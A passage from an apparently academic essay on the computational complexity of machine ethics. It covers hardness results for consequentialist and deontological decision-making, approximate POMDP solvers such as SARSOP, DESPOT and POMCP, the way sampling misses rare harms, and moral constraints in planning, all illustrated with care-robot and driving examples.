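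Predicting outcomes is also difficult. A common tool is the Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows link each variable to those that depend on it. In Stenseke's example, a public holiday affects how many operators are working at a railway station, which affects how stressed they are and so the chance of a runaway trolley. If the variables form a simple chain, the computing time grows in proportion to the chain's length. For networks in general, calculating an exact probability is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Approximating the probability within a guaranteed margin is NP-hard too. One approximate method is fast if none of the conditional probabilities is close to zero, but the probabilities of moral disasters often are.

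Stenseke's third source of difficulty is a world that changes while the agent's attention is elsewhere. In a kindergarten with more children than babysitters, a babysitter learns what a child is doing only by attending to it, and the others may get into mischief in the meantime. Mathematicians call this the restless bandit problem. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1994 that even deciding whether the best achievable reward is above zero is PSPACE-hard. Any approximation method with a guaranteed ratio to the best reward could also decide this, so no such method can be fast in general if, as is commonly believed, PSPACE-hard problems have no fast algorithms. A guarantee becomes possible if the number of children being watched has to match the number of babysitters only on average.

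### Whether rules are cheaper

If calculating consequences takes too long, a machine could follow rules instead. Deontology, the family of theories that judges acts by duties and prohibitions, looks well suited to computers, and Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel give some support to this impression. They studied how hard it is to judge a plan that somebody has already written, in a setting where every action has a known result. Stenseke reports what they found:

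| Moral principle | Difficulty of judging a given plan |
|---|---|
| Deontology, applied to acts and goals | Linear time |
| Principles based on avoiding harm | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarianism | PSPACE-complete |

A machine can judge a plan by deontological rules by reading through it once, looking for anything forbidden. Utilitarian judgment requires knowing whether some other plan would have turned out better, which may mean searching through all the others. Checking that a plan causes no harm is co-NP-complete, which roughly means that harm is easier to prove than to rule out. Suppose a plan counts as causing an injury if leaving out some of its actions would have prevented the injury. Anyone who has found the right actions to leave out can quickly prove that the plan caused it, but ruling this out for a plan of 20 actions may mean trying all 1,048,575 ways of leaving something out.

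These results are about judging plans, but an agent usually has to find one, and deontology helps much less with that. Removing the forbidden actions leaves an ordinary planning problem with fewer actions, which in general is still PSPACE-complete. The agent can avoid this problem if doing nothing is always permissible. Stenseke points out that a machine might best obey "do not harm others" by staying still, but a care robot that did so would leave the man on the floor.

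A rule of the form "if X, do Y" takes almost no time to carry out, but Stenseke observes that it works only if the machine can recognise X and Y is right in every case of X. The rule "if he has fallen, call an ambulance" is simple, but a care robot still has to work out whether he has fallen, which is the hard part. A rule against harming people is fairly easy to interpret for a self-driving car, since it mostly means not hitting them, but a classroom robot could harm a child in many ways that its designers never listed.

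Stenseke's analysis of the Golden Rule, which tells people to treat others as they would like to be treated, separates the time needed for computation from the information needed. An agent that consults only its own preferences has to check each action against each preference. If it consults everyone else's, comparing two actions against five preferences for each of eight billion people requires 80 billion checks. A computer doing a billion checks per second would finish in 80 seconds. But nobody knows the preferences of eight billion people, and a faster computer would not solve that problem.

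Rules can also be hard to compute in their own right. Many versions of deontic logic, a formal language for reasoning about what is obligatory and permitted, are intractable. For one fragment of a logic about agents bringing things about, no algorithm can always determine even whether a statement is consistent. Governatori and colleagues (2013) built a tractable deontic logic by severely limiting what it can express. Rules are therefore easier to compute than consequences for some tasks, such as checking a finished plan against a short list of rules, but this does not hold for the two kinds of theory in general.

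### From "no algorithm" to "no perfect machine"

On the strength of all this, Stenseke firmly concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". Whether that follows depends on what "perfect" means.

A hardness proof is about an infinite family of problems, and does not show that any one of them is hard. Any finite set of problems can be solved quickly by looking up the answers in a table, although someone has to compute the table first. A care robot will meet only finitely many situations in its working life. Many of the problems that make the general family hard are also artificial, because the usual way to prove hardness is to encode a logic puzzle as a planning problem. Stenseke assumes that real moral problems are at least as rich as simplified models of them, which is plausible for any one situation and its model. It doesn't follow that the situations a robot meets are as hard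 as the hardest problem someone could write.

Problems in PSPACE may be slow to solve, but a computer can solve any of them given enough time. Of the planning results above, only the undecidability proof rules out a general method altogether, and it concerns exact optimality over an infinite horizon.

Stenseke's conclusion holds for a machine that must find the exact best answer, in reasonable time, to every problem anyone could write down. Few people would demand this of a good doctor or judge. Another standard is the best that a particular machine could do. A computer with a fixed amount of memory can hold only finitely many programs, and at least one of them must do at least as well as any other, on average, in the situations the machine will meet. By that standard, a perfect program for the care robot exists, though finding it may be hopeless.

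The proofs leave nearly everything open about imperfect machines. They don't distinguish a robot that makes one slightly worse choice in a million from one that is wrong half the time, because neither is perfect. They do rule out some guarantees, such as near-optimal behaviour in every kindergarten, but a machine without such a guarantee may still do very well in the kindergarten where it works. Stenseke accepts that AI methods may come to outperform people on many tasks related to ethical decisions.

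The proofs also apply to people, provided that brains cannot compute anything that computers can't. Stenseke uses this to bring complexity theory into the philosophy and psychology of human morality, through what he calls a Moral Tractability Thesis. He reasons that if human moral thinking has to be tractable, there are limits to the problems we can reasonably expect a follower of any moral theory to solve. Some experiments offer some support for this idea. Greene and colleagues (2008) gave people an extra mental task while they judged moral dilemmas, and it slowed their utilitarian judgements but not the others. As Stenseke says, this doesn't prove that deontology as a theory requires less computation, because people may have learned their rules so well that they no longer need to think about them.

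Limited computing power can sometimes make agents behave better. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If two perfectly rational players know that they will play exactly 100 rounds, they betray each other from the start. Each knows that betrayal in the last round cannot be punished later, so cooperating in the round before gains nothing, and so on back to the first. Neyman showed in 1985 that cooperation can become stable if the players have too little memory to count the rounds.

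### Moral theories as ways of saving effort

If no agent can compute everything that matters, each has to choose what to leave out. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, offer a theory of this choice. They picture the moral world as a network in which the nodes are people and anything else that matters, and the links are the ways they affect one another. An agent decides how much of the network to represent separately, which they call breadth, and how many steps of consequences to follow, which they call depth and which is the same as a planner's horizon. Breadth, b, is the number of nodes plus the number of links in the agent's simplified network. With depth H and a computing budget B, the agent has to satisfy

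αb + βbHᵖ ≤ B

Here α and β are positive constants, and p is at least 1. The first term represents the resources needed to store the network, and the second represents those needed to follow events through it. If storage is a small part of the total, the greatest depth the agent can reach with fixed resources is proportional to 1/b^(1/p). Doubling the breadth therefore halves the depth if p is 1 and reduces it by about 29% if p is 2.

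Kanwal and colleagues define moral regret, the loss from leaving things out, as the value of the best plan minus the value of the plan that the limited agent chooses. In their example, a moderator looks after five social media accounts: two belong to extremists, two belong to moderates, and the fifth, the connector, links the two groups. Sanctioning an account calms it at once but also causes resentment, which spreads along its links and fades slowly. The moderator can sanction either the extremists alone or both the extremists and the connector.

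| Steps considered | Sanction the extremists | Sanction the connector too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

Suppose several moderators share the same values. One that looks two steps ahead sanctions all three accounts, because the spread of polarisation slows immediately and the backlash has barely begun. Its regret is about 0.32. One that looks ten steps ahead leaves the connector alone and has no regret. If a moderator's model treats the extremists and the connector as a single group, the moderator cannot sanction them separately, and its regret is also about 0.32 however far ahead it looks.

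Kanwal and colleagues then describe moral theories as different ways of using limited computation. Act utilitarianism, which judges each act by total welfare, uses it for breadth. Contractualism requires that an action be justifiable to each person it affects, and so involves considering a few people in depth. Deontology reduces the computation needed by ruling out some actions before the search begins. Virtue ethics relies on habits trained in advance and involves no looking ahead. They call these descriptions caricatures, but the descriptions offer an explanation of why people with the same values can disagree, and why a theory that seems right for a family quarrel may seem wrong for a national budget.

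The formula for the amount of computation leaves out the exponential growth that the theorems are about. Kanwal and colleagues acknowledge that planning may mean comparing exponentially many courses of action, and they adopt the formula as a simplification. If an agent with three actions had to compare every possible sequence, each extra step would triple the work, so doubling the available computation would not be enough to plan one more step. The agent in their model also knows its starting state and how the world works, so it doesn't face the problem of hidden facts.

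The authors say that they do not judge between moral theories, but their measure of regret is not fully neutral. They define the best plan as the one with the highest discounted sum of welfare over time. A rule against torture is then useful only insofar as it helps an agent with limited computation get close to that sum, and an agent with unlimited computation would have no reason to keep it. Many utilitarians think of moral rules this way. A Kantian, for whom the prohibition holds whatever the total, would object that the framework treats her theory as a way to approximate a utilitarian one.

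### Trusting a theory less when time is short

Szabo and Modgil (*Accounting for Context*, 2025) start from an agent that gives weight to several moral theories, and they change the weights when computing power runs short. In their example, a small firefighting robot is in a burning hospital in a country under military blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient or, in another room, a large supply of insulin that many diabetics will need if the blockade continues.

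Utilitarianism begins with a weight, or credence, of 0.6 and deontology with 0.4, representing the share of people who favour each theory. The robot hastily predicts that the blockade will last, which favours the insulin, but a fuller analysis would have shown otherwise. Szabo and Modgil therefore rate utilitarianism's reliability for the left room at 0.1 and leave every other rating at 1. They multiply each weight by its rating and rescale the results to add up to 1. For the left room, utilitarianism's weight falls to 0.06/0.46, or about 0.13. A more cautious version takes the smaller of the weight and the rating, which gives 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. For the right room, utilitarianism's weight stays at 0.6.

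The robot then scores each room by the weighted average of its values under the two theories. Saving the insulin has a value of 1 under utilitarianism and 0 under deontology, and saving the patient has values of 0 and 3. With the cautious version, the insulin scores 0.2 and the patient 1.2, so the robot saves the patient. The original weights would have given scores of 0.6 and 1.2, so the example shows how the adjustment works, but the adjustment doesn't change the robot's choice.

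In a second example, the adjustment does change the decision. Both theories are now forms of utilitarianism, and the left room is better under each, by 1 to 0 under the first and 4 to 3 under the second. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the left room scores 2.2 and the right room 1.2. The second theory has a simple rule for the right room, so its reliability rating there is 1, while all the other ratings are 0.1. After the adjustment, the left room still scores 2.2 but the right room scores 2.61, so the robot goes right even though the left room is better under both theories.

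This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires the overall ranking to put one action above another whenever every theory does. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of methods can violate it. They compare the result to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined, and argue that it is not a fault. The example gives some reason to doubt this. For the left room, both theories have a reliability of 0.1, and rescaling cancels the two reductions, so the robot treats two unreliable values as if they were reliable. For the right room, the theory that gives a value of 0 loses most of its weight, so the score rises. The robot's preference for the right room comes from this reweighting as much as from what it knows about either room.

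A planner can respond to a hurried prediction by trusting it less, without changing its view of morality. The robot, for example, could be less sure that the blockade will last. Suppose the insulin would save 24 people if the blockade lasts and nobody if it doesn't. A utilitarian robot should then save the insulin whenever it thinks the chance of a lasting blockade is above one in 24. Being unsure of the consequences may not change the utilitarian answer, and it is not in itself a reason to prefer a rule. Szabo and Modgil describe how agents might adjust their credences, but leave the question of whether agents ought to do so to philosophical work.

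### Truth and procedure

A faster processor would raise utilitarianism's weight in the firefighting robot but would not make utilitarianism any truer. Philosophers distinguish between a moral theory as a criterion, which determines which acts are right, and as a decision procedure, which an agent uses to choose. Stenseke notes that the classical utilitarians Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick put forward their principle as a criterion. Complexity proofs are about procedures, so on the face of it they leave the criterion untouched. Similarly, there is a fact about which opening moves in chess lead to a win, a loss or a draw with perfect play, and it does not depend on whether anyone can compute it.

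Stenseke is not fully satisfied with this answer, and asks what the point of moral theorising is if it cannot inform decisions. One could add that "ought" implies "can", so nobody can have a duty to perform the best act if nobody can work out what it is. But "can" is ambiguous. A nurse who doesn't know the code to a locked medicine cabinet can still enter the right four digits, in the sense that her fingers are able to press them. It would be best if she did, and we would not blame her for failing to. A consequentialist can say the same about an optimal plan that no computer could find.

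The proofs concern finding the best option, and comparing two options is often much easier. They therefore don't show that a moral criterion can never give guidance, which would make it hard to call it a moral theory. After two alarms, the care robot can calculate that calling an ambulance is better than leaving the man alone, without knowing whether some elaborate plan would be better than both.

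Complexity counts against using consequentialism as a procedure for every decision, and many consequentialists already accept this. Drivers stop at a red light without working out the effects of stopping, because a habit of stopping does more good than case-by-case calculation. A machine's designers can do the demanding calculations in advance and install the resulting rules, as long as they have foreseen the situations the machine will meet.

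The time an agent spends thinking also has consequences. If the care robot computes for ten minutes, the man spends ten more minutes on the floor, which is a harm like any other under the consequentialist criterion. By that criterion, an agent that insists on finding the best plan may be acting wrongly. The robot should stop computing when further thought is likely to do less good than acting at once. Finding that point exactly is another planning problem, so the robot will need a rough rule.

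## Approximate solvers and what their guarantees cover

A robot that may have to stop computing early needs a solver that can give a usable answer at that point. Kurniawati's review traces how such solvers developed. Before them, most test problems had fewer than 30 states, and the best programs took hours to solve them. Researchers made progress by working with a sample of the beliefs an agent could reach, instead of looking for the best policy for every possible belief. Most of the resulting solvers improve their answer gradually, so a user can stop them at any time.

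### Point-based solvers

If b is the probability that the man has fallen, leaving him alone is worth −100b, calling an ambulance is worth −30(1 − b), and looking is worth −12. Each value is a straight line when plotted against b, and the robot should take the action whose line is highest at its current belief. The lines cross at 0.12 and 0.6, the two thresholds in the robot's policy. With more states, each line becomes a flat surface, which a solver stores as a list of numbers called an alpha-vector.

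An exact solver keeps every line that is highest at some belief, and the number of lines can grow very rapidly with the horizon. A point-based solver picks some beliefs and keeps only the line that is highest at each. If it picks the beliefs 0.014, 0.33 and 0.69, it keeps all three lines and loses nothing. If it leaves out 0.33, it doesn't keep the line for looking, so a robot with a belief of 0.33 calls an ambulance, worth −20, instead of looking, worth −12.

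The choice of beliefs therefore matters a lot. Point-Based Value Iteration (PBVI) starts from the initial belief. It simulates each action once from every belief in its set and, for each of those beliefs, adds the resulting belief that is farthest from the ones already in the set. It then updates the values backwards, adding each action's immediate reward to the value of the best stored line after each observation. Kurniawati reports that PBVI took about 50 hours on Tag, a game with 870 states in which a robot hunts a target that runs away.

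A later solver, HSVI2, keeps a lower and an upper estimate of the value of each belief. The lower estimate is the value of the policy found so far, and the upper one starts as the value the agent could get if it saw the state. A care robot that could see the man would always act correctly, so its upper estimate starts at 0. HSVI2 explores where the gap between the estimates matters most, and it found a better policy for Tag in two hours. SARSOP concentrates on beliefs that a good policy would lead to, and drops an action once its upper estimate falls below another action's lower estimate. It found an even better policy in six seconds. Faster computers may explain some of the overall 30,000-fold speedup, but they can hardly explain all of it.

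The gap also limits how far the policy can be from the best one. If the estimates at the initial belief are 0.5 apart, the policy's value is within 0.5 of the best possible value. But according to Kurniawati, on most realistic robot problems these solvers often stop before the gap reaches the size the user asked for.

### Searching through simulated futures

Point-based solvers usually compute a whole policy in advance. An online solver simulates possible futures to plan only for the current belief, takes one action, updates the belief and plans again.

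Suppose the care robot has heard one alarm and has a fourth option: waiting a minute for another reading before deciding. If the alarm sounds again, calling is worth −9.2, and if the sensor is silent, leaving the man alone is worth −5.9. Weighting these values by their probabilities and subtracting 2 for the wait gives −9.3, so waiting is better than looking.

An online solver can estimate this without doing the exact calculation. It draws a state from the belief, "fallen" one time in three, and then draws the sensor's next reading. Here are six futures drawn this way, with the result of each plan:

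| Future | Man | Next reading | Leave | Call | Look | Wait, then call only after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fine | Silence | 0 | −30 | −12 | −2 |
| 2 | Fallen | Alarm | −100 | 0 | −12 | −2 |
| 3 | Fine | Silence | 0 | −30 | −12 | −2 |
| 4 | Fine | Alarm | 0 | −30 | −12 | −32 |
| 5 | Fallen | Alarm | −100 | 0 | −12 | −2 |
| 6 | Fine | Silence | 0 | −30 | −12 | −2 |
| Average | | | −33.3 | −20 | −12 | −7 |

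The robot correctly waits, but it values waiting at −7 instead of −9.3. None of the six sampled futures contains both a fallen man and a silent sensor, the only case in which this plan leaves him on the floor. That case has a probability of one in 30, so 82% of six-future samples would miss it. A sample of 500 futures would include it about 17 times.

*DESPOT* (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016) describes a solver that tests every plan on the same fixed set of futures, much as in this table. It saves computation by following only the observations that occur in those futures. With four actions and 1,024 possible observations, a full search tree three steps deep has about 69 billion branches at its last level. With 500 sampled futures, the solver's tree has at most 32,000. The solver also subtracts a small penalty for each decision point in a plan, to avoid choosing a complicated plan that happens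 to suit the sample.

POMCP, which Silver and Veness (2010) introduced in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, simulates one possible future at a time and needs only a simulator, not a table of probabilities. It favours actions that have done well so far or that it has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a point it has not visited, POMCP chooses the remaining actions with a simple default rule.

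POMCP's default rule can mislead it. Ye and colleagues designed a problem with only ten states, in which a man is crossing a bridge in the dark. Each step forward loses 1 point, and calling for rescue loses 20 points plus his distance from the start. He should keep walking. But the default rule was to call for rescue at once, so walking a little way first looked worse than calling immediately. POMCP called for rescue and scored −20, while DESPOT, with the same default rule, walked across and scored −7.4. There are fewer than 180,000 possible plans of up to ten steps, so a program could have tried them all.

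### How large a problem they can handle

DESPOT and POMCP have also handled enormous problems:

| Solver | Problem | States | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBVI | Tag | 870 | About 50 hours in advance |
| SARSOP | Tag | 870 | 6 seconds in advance |
| DESPOT | Rover sampling rocks | 7.4 million | 1 second per step |
| POMCP, DESPOT | Pac-Man with hidden ghosts | About 10⁵⁶ | 1 second per step |
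| VOPP | Finding an open gate | About 3.6 × 10³⁹ | 0.01 to 1 second per step |

The Pac-Man problem has as many states as 186 yes-or-no facts would produce. By the earlier calculation, a solver that lists every state would take 110 years with only sixty facts. Online solvers sample possible futures instead of listing every state. The number of samples they need to estimate an average depends on how much the results vary, not on the number of states.

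VOPP, the solver in the last row, simulates up to 60,000 futures at once on a laptop's graphics processor. *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning* (Hoerger, Sudrajat and Kurniawati, 2025) reports that it reached the goal in 94% of runs of the gate problem, compared with 77% for the next best solver. It also handled a problem with 3,025 actions. In 2021, Kurniawati wrote that most solvers did well only with about 100 actions or fewer.

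Hoerger and colleagues also sent a simulated robot across a hall containing 300 people, who could be shy or curious. The robot gained 1,000 points for reaching the far side and lost 200 for bumping into someone, 25 for yelling at people to move, and 1 for each step. It always got across. When everyone was curious, it bumped into an average of 0.8 people and yelled an average of 12 times per crossing. The bumps may come from the solver's approximations, the crowd's randomness or the rewards, and the results don't separate these causes.

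The rewards could produce some of them. With the paper's discount factor of 0.97, a goal 124 steps away is worth about 23 now, so the robot should not bump into anyone to reach it. Within about 50 steps of the goal, the discounted value exceeds 200, and a robot that had to choose between one bump and never arriving would choose the bump. People near the exit therefore get less protection than people near the entrance, which is presumably unintended.

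The fastest results come from driving. *Vec-QMDP* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports planning times of 9 to 14 milliseconds for a simulated car in city traffic, using 64 futures, nine manoeuvres and an eight-second horizon. Predicting what other road users would do brought the total to 65 milliseconds. An earlier solver that worked through the futures one at a time took 503 milliseconds.

Their solver gains some of this speed by assuming that everything hidden becomes known after the first action. For the care robot, this would make waiting worth −2, because the calculation would treat the man's condition as known a minute later. Calling is worth −2.7 after three alarms, when the robot's belief is 0.91, so it would still wait, although calling at once is better. If Cake or Death had an action that did nothing, a planner of this kind would value it at 2, the same as asking, because it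 would assume that the moral truth is revealed either way. The assumption therefore removes a moral planner's reason to ask questions. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that it limits active information gathering, but they argue that it suits driving and report that a bonus for reducing uncertainty partly makes up for it.

### When approximation is provably easier

The number of states is therefore a poor guide to difficulty compared with the number of different beliefs the agent might come to hold. If the care robot listens to ten readings, it can hear 1,024 different sequences of alarms and silences. But its belief about whether the man has fallen depends only on the number of alarms, so it can end up with only 11 different beliefs, and several of those are almost the same.

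*What Makes Some POMDP Problems Easy to Approximate?* (Hsu, Lee and Rong, 2007) proves that a solver can find an approximately optimal policy in time polynomial in the covering number, which is the number of small regions of a fixed size needed to cover every reachable belief. *Covering Number as a Complexity Measure for POMDP Planning and Learning* reports that, on several small test problems, the covering number predicted difficulty far better than the number of states did.

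Hsu and colleagues proved that the problem is still NP-hard even when few beliefs are reachable under the best policy. A guarantee for this case would be more useful, since a good policy avoids most other beliefs. The problem can be solved in polynomial time given a suitable set of beliefs that covers the important ones, but SARSOP has to estimate which beliefs these are, with no guarantee that it will find them quickly.

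Informative observations also make planning easier. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, require that different beliefs about the state give noticeably different probabilities for what the agent will observe. The care robot's sensor meets this condition, but an alarm that sounded half the time whether or not the person had fallen would not. When the condition holds, old evidence gradually stops mattering, so the agent can choose nearly as well from a short recent history as from the full one.

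The resulting planning time is quasipolynomial, meaning it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. For a problem of size 1,000, a typical polynomial such as n³ gives 10⁹ steps, a quasipolynomial such as n raised to the power log₂ n gives about 10³⁰, and 2ⁿ gives about 10³⁰¹. The result is a theoretical advance, but quasipolynomial time doesn't meet the strict definition of tractable. A related paper, *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs (2026)*, concerns another special class.

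Hidden moral facts often don't meet the condition. In Cake or Death, the agent observes the same thing whether baking or killing is right, until it asks. The care robot has the same problem if it doesn't know whether the man would mind being woken, because no bedroom sensor detects that.

### What a small error can hide

DESPOT does have a general guarantee about the policy it finds. Ye and colleagues proved that, with high probability,

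V(found) ≥ (1 − α)/(1 + α) × V(π) − R/((1 + α)(1 − γ)) × E

Here π is any policy chosen for comparison, α is any number between 0 and 1, and rewards range from 0 to R after a constant is added to remove negative values. E is an error term that shrinks with more futures and grows with more decision points in π. The guarantee is therefore better for problems that have a good policy with few decision points.

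With realistic numbers, the guarantee is weak. Consider a problem with 500 futures, four actions, two observations, a search depth of 90 steps, γ of 0.95, R of 1,000 and a comparison policy with three decision points. The highest possible total is 20,000. Even if the comparison policy achieves it, the formula guarantees only about 4,900, at 95% confidence and with the most favourable α. DESPOT does much better than this in tests (on Tag it scored −6.2, close to SARSOP's −6.0), so the tests are a stronger reason to trust it than the theorem is. The error also grows in proportion to R, so a larger penalty for a death loosens the guarantee for everything else.

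Suppose a solver had a much better guarantee, that its plan was never more than 1 below the best value. If a death counts 1,000 and a minute's delay counts 1, the error could be a minute's delay or an added 0.1% chance of death. Over 1,000 such decisions a year, a care home could expect either about 17 hours of extra waiting or one extra death. These outcomes are equally bad in the model, so the guarantee does not distinguish between them, though a family would want to know which to expect.

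Sampling can miss rare harms. Suppose that moving the man without a neck brace kills him one time in 1,000, and that fetching a brace takes half a minute and removes the risk. Moving him at once has an expected value of −1, and fetching the brace first has a value of −0.5, so the robot should fetch it. But if the robot samples 500 futures, the chance that none of them includes the death is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%, and in that case it estimates the risk as zero and moves him at once.

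When none of the 500 sampled futures contains a death, raising the penalty for a death to a million doesn't help, because the solver multiplies the penalty by a frequency of zero. In the other 39% of cases, at least one future contains a death, so the robot estimates the risk at 0.2% or more, at least twice the true figure of 0.1%. With 64 futures, as in the driving planner, ordinary sampling would miss the death 94% of the time. With 60,000 futures, it would almost never miss the death, but it would still miss a one-in-a-million harm 94% of the time.

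A solver can underestimate even common harms when it divides its sampled futures among many possible observations. Ye and colleagues showed this with a problem in which an adventurer can drive across rough ground towards a treasure. Each move has a 50% chance of wrecking his vehicle, and he should stay where he is. When his sensor had two possible readings, 500 futures were enough, and the solver always chose to stay. With 50 possible readings, only about five futures remained for each reading after the first step. The solver then often underestimated the damage, and in about half of the trials it chose to drive. The penalty for complicated plans fixed this, raising the average score from −6.06 to 0, the best possible.

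### Making rare harms count

One remedy is importance sampling, which simulates dangerous events more often than they really happen and then gives each one less weight. The care robot could sample the fatal injury in 10% of its futures instead of 0.1% and weight each death by 0.01. About 50 of 500 futures would then contain a death, so the chance of missing it would be negligible, and the average would still come out at −1.

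Jin and colleagues use this method to prepare for aggressive driving. Their program picks out vehicles whose predicted paths may cross the car's own and simulates hazardous behaviour by them more often. But it does this after the search has chosen the sequence of manoeuvres, when refining the car's exact path. In hard traffic scenes the planner scored 96.8 out of 100 on collisions, slightly better than a slower solver's 96.3, but the car was still at fault in some collisions.

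Importance sampling requires someone to know in advance which dangers to look for. If the designer samples neck injuries heavily, the extra samples won't help reveal that the robot might also block the man's airway. The method also leaves fewer sampled futures for ordinary events, and a badly chosen sampling scheme can weight a few futures so heavily that they dominate the average.

A planner can maximise a risk-sensitive objective instead of the overall average. One common choice is conditional value at risk, the average result over some worst fraction of cases, such as the worst 1%. Suppose the neck brace is three minutes away. Fetching it is now worth −3 and moving the man at once is still worth −1 on average, so an ordinary planner moves him. Among the worst 1% of results from moving him, one in ten is a death, which makes their average −100. A planner that maximises the average of the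 worst 1% therefore fetches the brace.

This objective gives rare disasters more influence, but it needs even more sampling. The worst 1% of 500 futures is five futures, and 61% of the time none of them contains the death. A plan that looks best at the start by this measure may also no longer look best halfway through, so the solver may need to keep track of how badly things have gone so far, which makes the problem larger. Somebody must also decide whether to consider the worst 1% or the worst 10%, which is a moral decision about how much ordinary benefit to give up for protection against disaster.

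The designer can instead set a chance constraint, a form of moral constraint that limits the probability of a specified harm. Suppose the man's risk of death may not exceed one in 2,000. Always moving him at once would exceed that limit. But if the remaining rewards count only delay, the best policy within the limit is to toss a coin, fetching the brace on heads and moving him at once on tails, because his risk is then exactly one in 2,000. Most people would find it strange to decide a man's safety by a coin toss in order to use up the permitted risk. A designer can forbid coin tosses, but that generally makes the best policy harder to find.

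A program must also check that a plan satisfies its chance constraints. With ordinary sampling, it needs about 6,000 simulated futures without a death to be 95% confident that the risk is below one in 2,000. Sometimes no plan satisfies the limit, because moving the man and leaving him on the floor are both too dangerous, and the designer then needs another rule for choosing between them. The designer must also specify what the limit covers, because a limit of one in 2,000 per decision still allows five expected deaths in 10,000 decisions.

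### Good bounds on a wrong model

An error bound also compares policies using the model's probabilities, so it holds even when those probabilities are wrong. Suppose the designer of the care robot thinks that moving the man without a brace kills him one time in 100,000, when the true figure is one in 1,000. The brace is half a minute away. In the model, moving him at once has a value of −0.01 and fetching the brace first has a value of −0.5, so an exact solver selects moving him at once, with zero error. Under the true probability, moving him at once has a value of −1, so the robot has chosen the worse action.

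Kurniawati is not very worried about inaccurate models. She reports a robot demonstration in which a planner using very rough estimates, learned from little data, succeeded 100% of the time, while plans made without considering uncertainty succeeded 35% of the time. This is good evidence that a rough model of uncertainty can be much better than none. It is weaker evidence about rare harms, because a robot that kills someone once in 1,000 tasks would probably also have a perfect record after a few dozen tasks.

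A planner can include some of its uncertainty about the model in the hidden state. The robot could consider death rates of one in 1,000, one in 10,000 and one in 100,000, and assign a probability to each. If it thought them equally likely, its average estimate of the risk would be 0.037%. Moving the man would be worth −0.37, so the robot would still not fetch the brace. It would do so only if it gave the highest rate a probability of about one half or more. Kurniawati warns that the problems produced this way are often too large for existing solvers.

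Some recent planners learn the model instead. *VOiLA (2026)* combines online planning with diffusion models, neural networks that generate possible outcomes by gradually removing random noise. If the training data contain no fatal neck injuries, such a model may never generate one, and sampling more futures from it will not help.

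## Driving under moral rules: ethics as a constraint on the planner

A designer who knows that an action is unacceptable can forbid it, instead of giving it a penalty and hoping that the planner avoids it. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021) build a general approach on this idea in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*. Their system specifies the task, such as driving across a city quickly, separately from the moral rule. The planner finds the policy that does the task best among those that obey the rule.

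The usual alternative is to put the ethics into the reward function, as the care robot's designers did when they set the penalty for entering the bedroom at 12. Svegliato and colleagues object that a small change to a reward function can cause large changes in an agent's behaviour that are hard to predict. A single scale also has to weigh, say, minutes of travel time against danger to pedestrians. Developers who adjust the numbers until the car seems to behave well may never notice what weighting they have chosen.

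Suppose the man has said that nobody may enter his room at night. This rule stops the care robot from looking in after one alarm, so it has to choose between leaving him alone, worth −33.3, and calling an ambulance, worth −20. It calls the ambulance, so the rule reduces the expected value by 8. Svegliato and colleagues define the price of morality as the largest such loss in any state. If we treat the robot's beliefs as states, the largest loss is about 11, when the robot believes the probability of a fall is 0.23.

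They describe the task model as "amoral", but the 11 includes the harm to a man lying on the floor. The task itself is often morally important, and a constraint takes priority over all of it, so deciding what counts as the task and what counts as the rule is already a moral decision. A car taking somebody to work can reasonably put safety first and let the journey take longer, but for an ambulance the length of the journey is also a matter of safety.

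A constraint on the whole policy can prevent some violations that a simpler device, the ethical governor, can't, because the governor checks each action only just before the machine performs it. A governor that forbids stopping on a level crossing may let a car follow a queue onto the tracks, because driving forward is permitted, and the car may then be unable to leave. A planner that plans the whole journey can make the car wait before the crossing.

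### The linear program

Svegliato and colleagues find the best permitted policy with a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to limits on other weighted sums of them. Here the unknowns are the occupancy measures μ(s, a). Each is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later times counting for less because of the discount factor.

Suppose a car will drive along two roads, one after the other, and that each has light pedestrian traffic with probability 0.8. If the car speeds whenever traffic is light, then, leaving out discounting, the occupancy measure for speeding is 0.8 on each road. The full program is:

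maximise Σ μ(s, a) T(s, a, s′) R(s, a, s′)

subject to

Σ μ(s′, a′) = d(s′) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) μ(s, a), for every state s′

μ(s, a) ≥ 0, for every state s and action a

c(μ)

The first line is the total reward. (The paper leaves out T here, presumably by oversight.) The equation below it requires the number of times the agent acts in s′ to equal the probability of starting there, d(s′), plus the discounted number of times it arrives there. Without this condition, a solver could place the car at its destination from the beginning. The last line, c(μ), is the moral constraint.

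A rule against speeding sets the occupancy measure for speeding to zero on both roads. A rule that allows speeding at most once on average requires the two measures to add up to no more than 1. If speeding saves more time on the first road, the car speeds there whenever traffic is light, which uses 0.8 of this allowance. The remaining 0.2 lets it speed on the second road in a quarter (0.2/0.8) of the light-traffic cases. Under the best permitted policy, the car therefore chooses at random whether to speed on the second road when traffic is light, as the care robot did when it tossed a coin to decide about the neck brace.

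Svegliato and colleagues also mention a way to get a policy without random choices, which is to take the action with the highest occupancy measure in each state. The resulting policy can break the rule. If the limit were 1.3 instead of 1, the original policy would speed on the second road in 62.5% of light-traffic cases. The policy without random choices would speed in all of them, which raises the average to 1.6, above the limit.

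Some methods solve any linear program in polynomial time. The simplex method, which the paper suggests using, can take exponential time on specially designed problems but is usually fast.

### Forbidden states, duties and exemplars

The paper expresses three moral theories as constraints. Divine command theory holds that an act is wrong if God forbids it. The version for planners takes a set F of forbidden states and requires that

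T(s, π(s), f) = 0, for every state s and every f in F

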